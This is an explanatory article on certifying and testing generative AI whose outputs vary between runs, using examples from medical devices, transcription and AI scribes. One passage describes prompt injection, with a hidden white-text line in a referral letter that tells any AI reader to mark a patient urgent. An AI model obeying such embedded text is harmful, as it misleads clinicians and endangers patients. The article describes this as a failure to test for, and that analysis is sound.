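# Assurance of generative AI models whose outputs vary from run to run

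## What assurance means, and how a predictive model is certified

Assurance uses evidence and argument to give justified confidence that a system is fit for a stated use. The established methods for assuring artificial intelligence were developed around predictive models, which are trained to return a class, score or number from a fixed set or range, such as "disease detected" or "disease not detected". A frozen predictive model gives the same output for the same input. A generative model, which produces new content such as text, speech transcripts or images, may answer the same request differently each time, and usually more than one answer is acceptable.

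The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, treats the regulation of generative products as an open question. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA briefing paper for its outside advisers, describes non-generative models as "generally considered reproducible" and notes that makers may intend generative products to give different outputs for the same input. Repeatability matters a good deal to regulators. Draft EU rules for medicine factories, for example, would reserve critical tasks for models that give the same output whenever they receive the same input.

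### Evaluation, assurance and certification

Evaluation measures a model's performance by running it on test cases and comparing the results with what they should have been. Usage varies a little. *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), uses "testing" for the whole system, including its infrastructure and interfaces, and "evaluation" for the model inside it. Testing and evaluation together supply the evidence for assurance. Assurance also needs an argument that the results apply to the intended use, for example that the test cases resemble the people who will encounter the system.

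Certification is a formal statement by a competent body that a system has met criteria set in advance. The definition in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), is nearly the same but also requires the body to be independent, so certification depends on an independent evaluation. The criteria must be set in advance because a developer who picks the pass mark after seeing the results can always pass. Certification can be voluntary or a condition of sale, in which case it amounts to a licence. Most new kinds of medical device need permission before sale. NTIA thought it impractical to require certification for all AI systems and noted a concern that licensing favours established firms.

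A certificate covers one version of a system, for one use, under stated conditions, at a stated level of performance. If a hospital installs a newer version or uses the system on a different group of patients, the certificate no longer applies, even if the product's name is the same.

### How the two kinds of model produce output

A trained classifier is a fixed function. It computes a score $s = f(x)$ from an input $x$, and its output is positive if $s$ is at or above a threshold $t$ and negative otherwise. "Frozen" or "locked" means that nobody changes $f$ or $t$ any more, so the same $x$ always gives the same score and the same output. Lowering $t$ detects more cases of disease but raises more false alarms, so the developer has to fix $t$ before the test.

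A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step its network gives every token $i$ in the vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the network compute new scores for the next position.

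Suppose the text so far is "The scan looks" and only three tokens are possible, with scores 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Score | exp(z/T) at T = 1 | Probability at T = 1 | exp(z/T) at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | 54.60 | 86.7% |
| unclear | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | 7.39 | 11.7% |
| abnormal | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | 1.00 | 1.6% |

Halving the temperature makes the most likely word more likely but leaves the others possible. The chance that two runs pick the same word is the sum of the squared probabilities, about 51% at the higher temperature and 77% at the lower. If twenty steps in a row had the probabilities in the right-hand column, two runs would match throughout about once in 200 tries. Real text varies less than this because grammar nearly determines many tokens, but a single different word early on changes the scores for everything after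 it. At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random.

A language model's weights can be as fixed as a classifier's. Many classifiers also use the same formula as language models, softmax, with the temperature set to 1, to compute a probability for each class. They then compare the result with a threshold, whereas the language model's software samples a token at random according to the probabilities.

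### The evidence behind IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. The IDx-DR system screens photographs of the eye for it. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the image. The example is now historical, but its file shows every part of the evidence. The maker has since renamed the system LumineticsCore, the name used in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*. Innolitics, a consultancy, hosts a copy of the FDA's decision summary on its website as *IDx-DR*. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial.

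Version 2.0.0 US of the software is intended to detect "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy in adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The photographs must be taken with a Topcon NW400 camera and must be in colour, in focus and of good quality. A warning on the label excludes use for other diseases, including glaucoma.

The system takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks their quality and prompts the operator to retake them if they are poor. Separate detectors then look for lesions that eye doctors associate with the disease, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits called exudates. Another algorithm combines the detectors' results into a single output for the patient, either "detected" or "not detected".

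The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices between January and July 2017. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same patients and scanned the thickness of their retinas. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these photographs by majority vote, without seeing the system's output, and their grades were the reference standard. IDx, the system's maker, paid for the trial, and the study's authors designed it with advice from the FDA. To keep the company from interfering with the results, an outside contractor held the locked system until the data were final.

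The trial's two main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. Of the 900 people, 892 completed all procedures and 819 had both a usable reference grade and a result from the system.

| | Correct / total | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Value the trial had to rule out | Published target |
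|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 / 198 | 87.4% | 81.9–91.7% | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 556 / 621 | 89.5% | 86.9–91.8% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

Abràmoff and colleagues present the result as exceeding 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and the FDA summary calls these figures performance thresholds. The trial's formal hypothesis tests used lower thresholds. To succeed, the trial had to exclude both a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%, with a 2.5% risk of a false pass on each test. The estimated sensitivity is above 85%, but its interval extends down to 81.9%. The evidence therefore rules out a true sensitivity of 75% but not one of 83%. The whole interval for specificity lies above the published 82.5%.

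Midway through, the trial began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar in order to find enough cases, and the planned analysis corrected specificity for this. The corrected figures are 87.2% for sensitivity and 90.7% for specificity. The analysis also left out 73 people who had finished the procedures, 40 of them because they had no reference grade. If the system had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%, which still narrowly excludes 75%.

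### Why one run per patient was enough

The interval for sensitivity comes from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials with the same chance of success. Here the trials are the 198 patients with the disease and a success is a detection. The estimate is $\hat{p} = 173/198 = 0.874$, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.874 \times 0.126}{198}} \approx 0.0236.$$

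Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 82.7% to 92.0%. The exact method avoids the approximation. Its lower end is the sensitivity at which 173 or more detections would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the sensitivity at which 173 or fewer would. That interval runs from 81.93% to 91.66%, the figures in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a copy of the FDA's 2022 summary for a later version of the system. (The 2018 summary has a slightly higher upper end, 92.9%.)

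The only source of chance in this calculation is which patients happened to enrol, because the software gives the same result every time it reads the same photographs. Running IDx-DR ten times on each patient's photographs would yield 1,980 results but no more information than the original 198. A statistician who treated the 1,980 as independent would make the interval about three times too narrow. The regulation for this type of device, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, forbids makers from assuming without justification that several samples from one patient are independent.

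A model with varying outputs could have gone through the same trial. One run per patient, on a random sample of patients, would still estimate the average sensitivity, and the binomial interval would still be valid for that average. But an average of 87% could describe a model that always detects the disease in 87% of patients and never in the rest, or one that detects each patient's disease 87% of the time. One run per patient cannot distinguish between them. A second run would be useless with the first model, but with the second a clinic could run the model twice, refer anyone with a positive result, and miss fewer than 2% of patients with the disease if the runs were independent, though with more false alarms. Only the first description can fit a deterministic model, which always gives the same result for a given set of photographs.

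The photographs themselves do change, though, because the focus and lighting differ slightly each time an operator photographs the same eye. The IDx-DR file therefore contains a precision study, in which three operators with two cameras put 24 people, half of whom had the disease, through the full procedure ten times each. For 23 of the 24, every usable set of images produced the same output. The remaining person had nine negative results and one positive.

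The FDA summary calls this a study of repeatability and reproducibility. In the stricter sense, repeatability is how closely runs on an identical input under the same conditions agree, and a deterministic classifier is perfectly repeatable. The ten visits to the camera tested robustness, which is how well performance holds when the input or the conditions change in ways that should not matter. The summary's headline figure of 99.6% agreement also counts image sets, which makes the result look a little better than counting people would. One of the 24 people had a result that depended on the photograph, and the exact 95% interval for that proportion is 0.1% to 21%.

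A newer device of the same type, iPredict-DR, had a larger study, in which three operators repeatedly photographed 50 people, according to its clearance file (FDA, 2026). Repeat images by the same operator gave the same result in 94.7% of comparisons, and results from the three operators agreed in 91%. The pass mark was 80%. Assuming that the software always gives the same result for identical images, all of the disagreement came from differences between the images. Regulators have thus already accepted devices that may give the same patient different results on different occasions, and they asked for a measurement of how often this happens and a limit on it.

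### How such devices are reviewed now

IDx-DR had no predecessor on the market, so its maker used the De Novo route, which the FDA reserves for new types of device of low or moderate risk. The decision created a device type with its own list of requirements, called "special controls". Makers of later devices can use the 510(k) route by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists the original De Novo decision and seven 510(k) clearances up to July 2026.

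The special controls make the IDx-DR file a template for later devices of the same type. Under these rules, published in the eCFR, a maker must test clinical performance under the anticipated conditions of use, give a confidence interval for every performance measure, and evaluate how much the output varies with the user and the camera. The maker must also have a training programme for operators and a protocol that defines the level of technical change that could affect safety or effectiveness.

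The iPredict-DR clearance of July 2026 closely followed the template. Its trial analysed 871 people and again used certified readers in Wisconsin. Sensitivity was 85.6% (184 of 215, interval 80.3% to 89.7%) and specificity was 91.8% (602 of 656, interval 89.4% to 93.6%). The comparison device was IDx-DR.

Change control, the procedure that decides whether a modified system must be tested again before use, has advanced further than trial design. When the makers of IDx-DR replaced its image-quality algorithm, they tested version 2.3 without recruiting new participants, by running it on the photographs stored from the 2017 trial and comparing its results with the old version's. Sensitivity went from 87.4% to 87.7% and specificity from 89.5% to 90.1%, while the share of people who received a result fell from 96.4% to 95.2%. Because the software is deterministic, any difference on the same photographs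 comes from the update. With a model whose outputs vary from run to run, part of the difference would be due to chance. Even with a deterministic model, the risk that developers tune the product to the stored cases grows each time they reuse them.

For a successor system with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye, however, the company returned to primary care in 2023 and enrolled new patients at eight practices, as described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

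Makers can now agree on some changes with FDA beforehand. FDA's final guidance on how to do this is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a maker with such a plan can update its AI software after clearance without a new application for each change the plan covers. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

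There is much less evidence from after release. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* listing for this device type contains one adverse-event report, from 2025, which mentions glaucoma and raised eye pressure, both outside the intended use. A single report is weak evidence of safety, because a missed diagnosis is listed only if somebody notices and reports it.

### Failures that repetition does not prevent

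A model can produce the same output on every run and still be wrong. Predictive models can fail in at least five well-known ways, and generative models can fail in those ways and others.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | The output is wrong for an ordinary input | Sensitivity and specificity against an independent reference standard |
| Poor calibration | Scores do not match frequencies: far fewer than 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8 have the disease | Group cases by score and compare each group's average score with its observed rate |
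| Changed population | Patients, equipment or operators differ from those in the original test | Trials at new sites, results by subgroup, monitoring in use |
| Reliance on irrelevant cues | The model responds to something that merely accompanied the disease in its training data | Cases in which the cue and the disease come apart; removal of the cue |
| Inputs altered to deceive | Small deliberate changes flip the output | A search for the smallest change that flips it |

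IDx-DR missed 25 people with the disease and raised 65 false alarms. Given the same photographs, it would make the same 90 mistakes again. This helps auditors, because anyone can reproduce an error and study it, but it also means that only new photographs or a doctor can correct a patient's wrong result.

Calibration matters a great deal for models that report a risk as a percentage, because a doctor may treat a patient at 30% and wait at 10%. Such a model can rank patients correctly by risk and still get every percentage wrong. Calibration matters little to users of IDx-DR, who see a result but no score.

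Performance can change a lot when the population or setting changes. An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues expected a drop and offer three likely reasons: novice operators took worse pictures, the trial was less selective about patients, and the Wisconsin readers worked from stereoscopic images that covered more than twice the area the system could see. The third reason made the test stricter, not the model weaker, so the ten-point difference overstates the loss from leaving the laboratory, though it is impossible to tell from the trial by how much.

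A positive result is less likely to be correct in a population where the disease is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the trial, 173 of the 238 people with a positive output (73%) had the disease. About a quarter of all participants had it, partly because the trial deliberately recruited high-risk patients. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity imply that only 48% of positive results are correct. The trial found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity, but with only 25 missed cases across all groups, it could have overlooked a moderate effect.

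It did find that specificity was higher in people over 65. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, the probable cause is a membrane in the eye that is often highly reflective in younger people and can be mistaken for exudates. This is a mild case of a model responding to the wrong thing. It would be worse if most of the diseased eyes in the training data had been photographed with one hospital's camera and the model had learned to recognise the camera. The model would then score well in every test that used the same cameras. The designers of IDx-DR tried to limit the risk by building separate detectors for lesions that doctors already know. This design is a sensible reason to expect a lower risk, but the way to check is to test the model on photographs in which the suspected cue appears without the disease.

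A system's resistance to deliberate deception needs a separate test. An attacker who can alter an image may be able to turn a positive result into a negative one by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that overlapping lesion detectors make a system more robust to small changes in the image. The trial did not test resistance to attack, because its photographs came from ordinary patients and nobody was trying to fool the system.

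## How generative models fail and how much their answers vary

Generative models can fail in the same ways as classifiers, and in several other ways. The classifier IDx-DR has only two possible results for a usable set of photographs, so its testers knew every possible wrong output before the trial began. A model that writes a page of text can make a mistake in any sentence, in ways nobody listed beforehand.

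### Failures without a close counterpart in a classifier

Researchers call content in the output that has no basis in the input a fabrication, or hallucination. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, describe a recording whose only words are "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, transcribed these words roughly and then added a sentence about softened butter in a large mixing bowl. When the researchers submitted the same recording again, Whisper instead added a sentence about dipping sticks in egg wash. The contradiction between the two transcripts is a separate problem from the fabrication, because the content of the record depends on which run somebody kept.

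Generative models can also leave out information, the opposite error to fabricating it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a hospital pilot of an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. One draft left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed, and the error received the highest severity rating. Omissions are harder to catch than fabrications because the reader has to remember the missing information, with no sentence on the page to check.

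A model can also go beyond its intended scope. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), nine of the 20 AI scribes the province had approved fabricated information and made suggestions for treatment, such as a referral for therapy or blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned. A scribe's task is to write down the doctor's plan, and these systems added to it. IDx-DR cannot do this because its outputs only concern diabetic retinopathy. A language model can write about anything, so its limits have to come from instructions, filters or a human reviewer.

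In long conversations, a model's answers can drift, so that they no longer reflect what the user said earlier. Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy in the first message to a health chatbot and asks about antibiotics fifty messages later. The model computes its reply from the whole conversation, in which the allergy is now one line among hundreds. It may suggest amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, even if it would have answered correctly had the patient mentioned the allergy and asked the question in the same message.

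Finally, a language model may follow instructions hidden in the material it is supposed to process, an attack called prompt injection. The model receives instructions and material as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. For example, someone could add a line of white text to a referral letter, telling any AI system that reads it to mark the patient as urgent. Koenecke and colleagues warn that fabricated text, such as an invented invitation to sign up at a link, could also help such attackers.

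| Failure of a generative model | Nearest failure of a predictive model | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated content | False alarm | The invented content can be anything |
| Omission | Missed case | The rest of the output may be correct, which hides the gap |
| Contradiction between runs | None, if the model is frozen | The input is identical |
| Drift over a long conversation | Changed population | The change happens within one session, and the model's own replies contribute to it |
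| Leaving the intended scope | Use on an excluded disease | The model can do it without any user asking |
| Following hidden instructions | Inputs altered to deceive | The attacker writes ordinary sentences and can choose what the model does |

### Five sources of variation

Two people who ask the same product the same question may get different answers for several unrelated reasons, and setting the temperature to zero removes only one of them.

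| Source | What differs between two runs | Persists at temperature zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The token that the software draws | No |
| Numerical effects in the serving system | Rounding in the arithmetic behind the scores | Yes |
| Wording and order of the input | The text of the request, though not its meaning | Yes |
| Path of a conversation | The earlier messages and replies | Yes |
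| Unannounced supplier updates | The model or software behind an unchanged name | Yes |

Sampling and numerical effects reduce repeatability in the strict sense, because the output varies even when the input is identical. Variation caused by wording or conversation path is a robustness issue. Supplier updates are a change control issue, but the user may not know that anything has changed.

Some suppliers no longer offer a temperature setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 has none. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) found that Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosts models from several companies, rejects the setting for Claude Opus 4.8. Where users can set the temperature to zero, tiny rounding differences between servers can still reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal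 probabilities, and the rest of the output may then differ too.

Palacios and colleagues instructed models to remove names, dates and other identifying details from medical notes. When they extended the instructions to mention local identifiers, such as hospital abbreviations, the share of identifiers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed rose from 95.8% to 97.5%, while the share that MiniMax M2.5 removed fell by 14 percentage points. The extension added information, so this is not a pure test of phrasing, but it does mean that a developer who changes models cannot assume that the old instructions will still work. *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* (da Silveira, Vega Centeno Olivera and colleagues) calls sensitivity to instructions "prompt brittleness" and lists it alongside randomness as a threat to the validity of experiments.

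In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the next input, so a small early difference in what the user or the model says leads to a different conversation. A tester who replays one fixed script covers only one possible conversation. Model updates are hard to test for because testers may see no sign of them. Bedrock's operators can update a model without changing its identifier, so Palacios and colleagues published the dates of their runs (30 May to 28 June 2026) and limited their conclusions to the models as served in that period.

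### How much answers vary

In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models on eight multiple-choice tests in February 2025. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the random seed (the number that starts a random-number generator) and repeated every test ten times. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. The table gives some of their results for prompts with a few worked examples.

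| Model and test | Right in all ten runs | Median accuracy | Right in at least one run | Same answer in all ten | Same text in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, navigation puzzles | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 44% | 69% | 88% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 34% | 38% | 39% | 89% | 76% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 3% | 31.5% | 75% | 7% | 0% |

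GPT-4o scored 69% in mathematics. It got 44% of the questions right in every run and 12% wrong in every run, and its results on the remaining 44% varied between runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo was much less accurate but more consistent. Output length is a likely reason for the variation, since Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs vary more. Some of the variation may also come from the program that extracted the answers, which used hard-coded rules and could have misread answers in an unusual format.

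Atil and colleagues also ran Llama-3-8B, one of the five models, on their own hardware without any of the techniques suppliers use to speed up serving. Its results were the same every time, which suggests that the hosting, rather than the model, causes the variation at temperature zero.

These models are now old, but Palacios and colleagues found both very stable and very unstable behaviour in models from 2026. They ran their best systems five times each on ten notes containing 1,758 identifiers. Their main score, F1, combines recall, the share of identifiers that a system removes, with precision, the share of its removals that were necessary. One system, which used a single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 0.905 and 0.910 across its five runs. In a second system, Sonnet removed the identifiers and Claude Opus 4.8 then restored whatever it classified as harmless. This system scored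 between 0.890 and 0.942, and its unnecessary removals ranged from 116 to 327.

The two systems had almost equal averages. Anyone who had run each system once and saw the pair score 0.942 would have bought the pair, which is more expensive, although it did worse than the single call in four of its five trials. It is hard to say how much of the spread comes from chaining two models, because the pair also includes Opus, the model that does not accept a temperature of zero.

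An average can also stay the same while the individual answers behind it change. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps, many at a time, instead of writing from left to right. Ten runs of LLaDA-1.5 with the same seed were identical. When the researchers changed only the seed, pairs of runs disagreed on 12% of the questions in PIQA, a two-option test about everyday physical tasks. Mean accuracy did not clearly shift, because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The model's answers to a set of programming problems did not change.

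Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out exactly. In a test of pronoun resolution, the original LLaDA was 73.5% accurate on each of two types of graphics processor, although 0.6% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Fang and colleagues examined only one family of diffusion models in this detail, but no model's average score can show which answers changed.

### Invented speech in transcripts

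*Careless Whisper* is now mainly of historical interest, but it measured both fabrication and variation on a large scale. In April and May 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper twice, at its default temperature of zero. The recordings came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. The researchers then looked for cases where the two transcripts differed and there were more words than the speaker had said, and checked these by hand.

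Whisper's transcripts contained confirmed invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. In 38% of these faulty transcripts, the invented text was harmful, for example because it added violence, a false diagnosis or a made-up name. When one speaker described a boy and an umbrella, Whisper added that the boy had killed a number of people. The rate was higher for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the control group (1.2%), probably because speakers with aphasia pause for longer.

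The 187 recordings produced 312 faulty transcripts, so 125 recordings failed in both runs and 62 in only one. A single run would have exposed about 156 of the 187 recordings. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that even two runs gave an undercount, because their method could not detect invented text that was identical both times.

In December 2023, after OpenAI updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. Some of the 62 that had failed once would have produced no invented text anyway, but chance cannot explain so large a drop. The researchers also reran 250 randomly chosen recordings and found one new case of invented text. The update clearly improved Whisper, but it also meant that an evaluation from May no longer described the product on sale in December.

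Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable invented text when they ran the 187 recordings through five competing services, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The test favoured the competitors, because the researchers had selected recordings on which Whisper failed. Newer speech models also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25% of files that contained only noise. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which Whisper large-v3 did so for 40% of a different set of recordings without speech. These inputs are deliberately difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) traces the fault to Whisper's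 training data, which nobody curated by hand and which may pair silence or music with arbitrary text.

Word error rate, the industry's usual measure, does not distinguish such inventions from minor errors. It adds up the substituted, inserted and deleted words and divides the total by the number of words spoken. If a model inserts a ten-word sentence about a killing into a thousand-word interview, the rate rises by one percentage point, the same as if it had written "a" for "the" ten times. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, therefore recommend that auditors report a separate hallucination rate.

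### Errors in medical notes

AI scribes turn a conversation into a structured note, which gives them more room for error than plain transcription. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, producing 565 notes. AI models proposed 13,678 possible errors, and a filter kept the 5,898 that seemed important. Two other models then tried to refute each of these, and 618 remained. By this count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Many of the errors concerned allergies and medication. Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination. After one consultation, two of the scribes recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly taken it back.

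Taylor and colleagues describe a pilot at the University of California, Davis in the summer of 2024, in which doctors checked 356 drafts of their own consultations. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, fabrications in 11.5%, and errors that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected in 5.3%. About a third of the drafts had some fault. This is close to the figure from Fox and colleagues, but probably by coincidence, because the doctors counted trivial errors too and worked from memory, whereas Fox and colleagues counted only important errors and checked them against transcripts.

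Published error rates for AI scribes are hard to compare. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary, mentions studies with hallucination rates of only 1–3%, but notes that some researchers count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions. Rates also depend on whether errors are counted per item or per note. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that could also see the patient's medicines got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, or 2%. In one of these errors, it recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". If a note has 20 items and errors are independent, a 2% error rate per item means that about a third of notes contain at least one error.

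The Ontario results look worse. Besides the fabrications, 12 of the 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed details about the patient's mental health in at least one of two simulated consultations. The consultant Will Falk objected that the tests took place several years ago and that newer systems are better (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). He may well be right, but the audit by Fox and colleagues suggests that serious errors remain common.

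### What a single test run fails to show

Running each test case once can give a good estimate of a model's average performance but miss how much its results vary on individual cases. *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5.6 that extracted information from 20 laboratory protocols, three times each. Its overall scores barely changed between runs, but its results on individual protocols varied. A laboratory that uses one of these protocols needs to know how the agent performs on that protocol, which the average doesn't show.

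One run is also not enough to choose reliably between models of similar quality. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well several models supported clinical claims with quotations, and ran the whole test three times. On one measure, GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.3%, 68.8% and 66.7%. GPT-5 mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 in all three rounds, but GPT-5.4's second score (81.3%) was higher than GPT-5 mini's first (78.3%), so comparing those two runs would have reversed the ranking.

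Occasional large failures are even easier to miss. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) reports repeated transcriptions of oral-history tapes using the same audio and prompt. On a tape that a Gemini model transcribed consistently, the word error rate had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. On two unstable tapes, single runs ranged from 39% to 525%. (The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.) A tester who happened to get 39% would have had no reason to suspect that other runs could be so much worse. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, a single test run has a 90% chance of missing it.

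A supplier that does its own testing can also choose which run to submit. Ontario's procurement agency sent its recordings to the suppliers, who generated the notes themselves. The suppliers had to attest that they had not edited the notes, but the Auditor General points out that they could have processed the recordings several times. The Auditor General recommends live demonstrations, which would prevent suppliers from picking the best result but would still show only one run.

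### Where variation is harmless or wanted

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) distinguishes variation in a model's text from variation in the process that uses the text. For example, GPT-4o worded its answer the same way in all ten runs for only 46% of the navigation puzzles, but it gave the same answer for 99.6%. A person would hardly notice the differences in wording, but a program that expects a fixed format might fail on some of the answers.

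Variation in content is sometimes acceptable too. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three runs. About 96% of the test cases were valid in each run, though the valid ones were not necessarily the same from run to run. Any valid test case will do, so this variation does no harm, and different cases may even expose different faults.

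Harmless variation is harder to recognise when the output is advice. In *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), a model wrote 20 exercise plans for each of several patients. Similarity between plans for the same patient averaged between 0.88 and 0.94, where 1 means identical, and was highest where the clinical constraints were clearest. But the measure compares general meaning, so two plans that differ only in the number of repetitions would score close to 1, even though that number could be the important part for a patient recovering from surgery.

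*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that variability is valuable in itself and that engineers should not try to remove it. This is plausible for brainstorming or fiction, where a user who asks again usually wants something new. For a clinical note, it applies at most to the phrasing. An AI scribe may word the history differently each time, but the drug, dose and allergies should be the same in every run.

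## The view that critical decisions need models that repeat themselves

One way to deal with models whose answers vary is to keep them away from important decisions. European medicines inspectors proposed such a rule in July 2025, in a draft addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards that medicine factories must meet. They are now reconsidering it. The arguments for the rule are mostly practical and concern testing and investigating mistakes.

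### Why repeatability helps

Suppose a camera on a filling line photographs every vial of medicine and a classifier accepts or rejects the vial. A deterministic classifier that rejected a photograph of a cracked vial during testing will reject the same photograph in the factory. As with IDx-DR, chance affects the test results only through the choice of test cases. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) describes validation as a claim about continuity, in which earlier test results only matter if the current system is closely enough connected to the one that passed.

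Repeatability also lets investigators reproduce an incident. If a cracked vial reaches a hospital, they can run the stored photograph through the same version of the classifier, see the same wrong result and check whether a proposed fix corrects it. If a varying model wrongly accepts that photograph in one run out of 100, they would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error again. Until they saw it, they could not tell whether the original result was a rare error or the system had since changed.

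Changes to a deterministic classifier are also easier to detect. The manufacturer can store 500 reference photographs with their outputs and rerun them every week, and a single different output proves that something has changed. With a varying model, the manufacturer has to compare error rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 2,200 independent cases from before the change and as many from after it.

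Finally, investigators can trace the cause of an output by altering one part of the input at a time. If they remove a reflection from the photograph and the output switches from "accept" to "reject", the reflection made the difference. LIME, a common tool for explaining individual predictions, makes many small alterations to an input and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. If the same input can produce different outputs, investigators need to run each alteration many times to separate its effect from chance.

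Some of these benefits depend less on repeatability than on control over the model. The weekly check misses any change that affects only photographs it doesn't include. A checksum, a short code computed from the model's file, reveals almost any change to the file. It works equally well for a language model if the manufacturer has the file, but a manufacturer that rents a model from a supplier usually doesn't. Drapeau points out that the industry already validates processes that vary, such as biological assays. Repeatability would solve only part of what Drapeau considers the harder problem, which is the combination of outputs that vary, training data that nobody outside the supplier can inspect, unreliable signals of confidence, and updates that the supplier controls.

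### The three scope rules

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates the inspectors who wrote the draft. They worked with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose members include regulators from outside the EU. The six-page text, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers machine-learning models in "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It has three rules about which models a manufacturer may use there:

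- The model must be static, so it cannot go on learning during use.
- It must give identical outputs for identical inputs.
- It must not be generative AI or a large language model.

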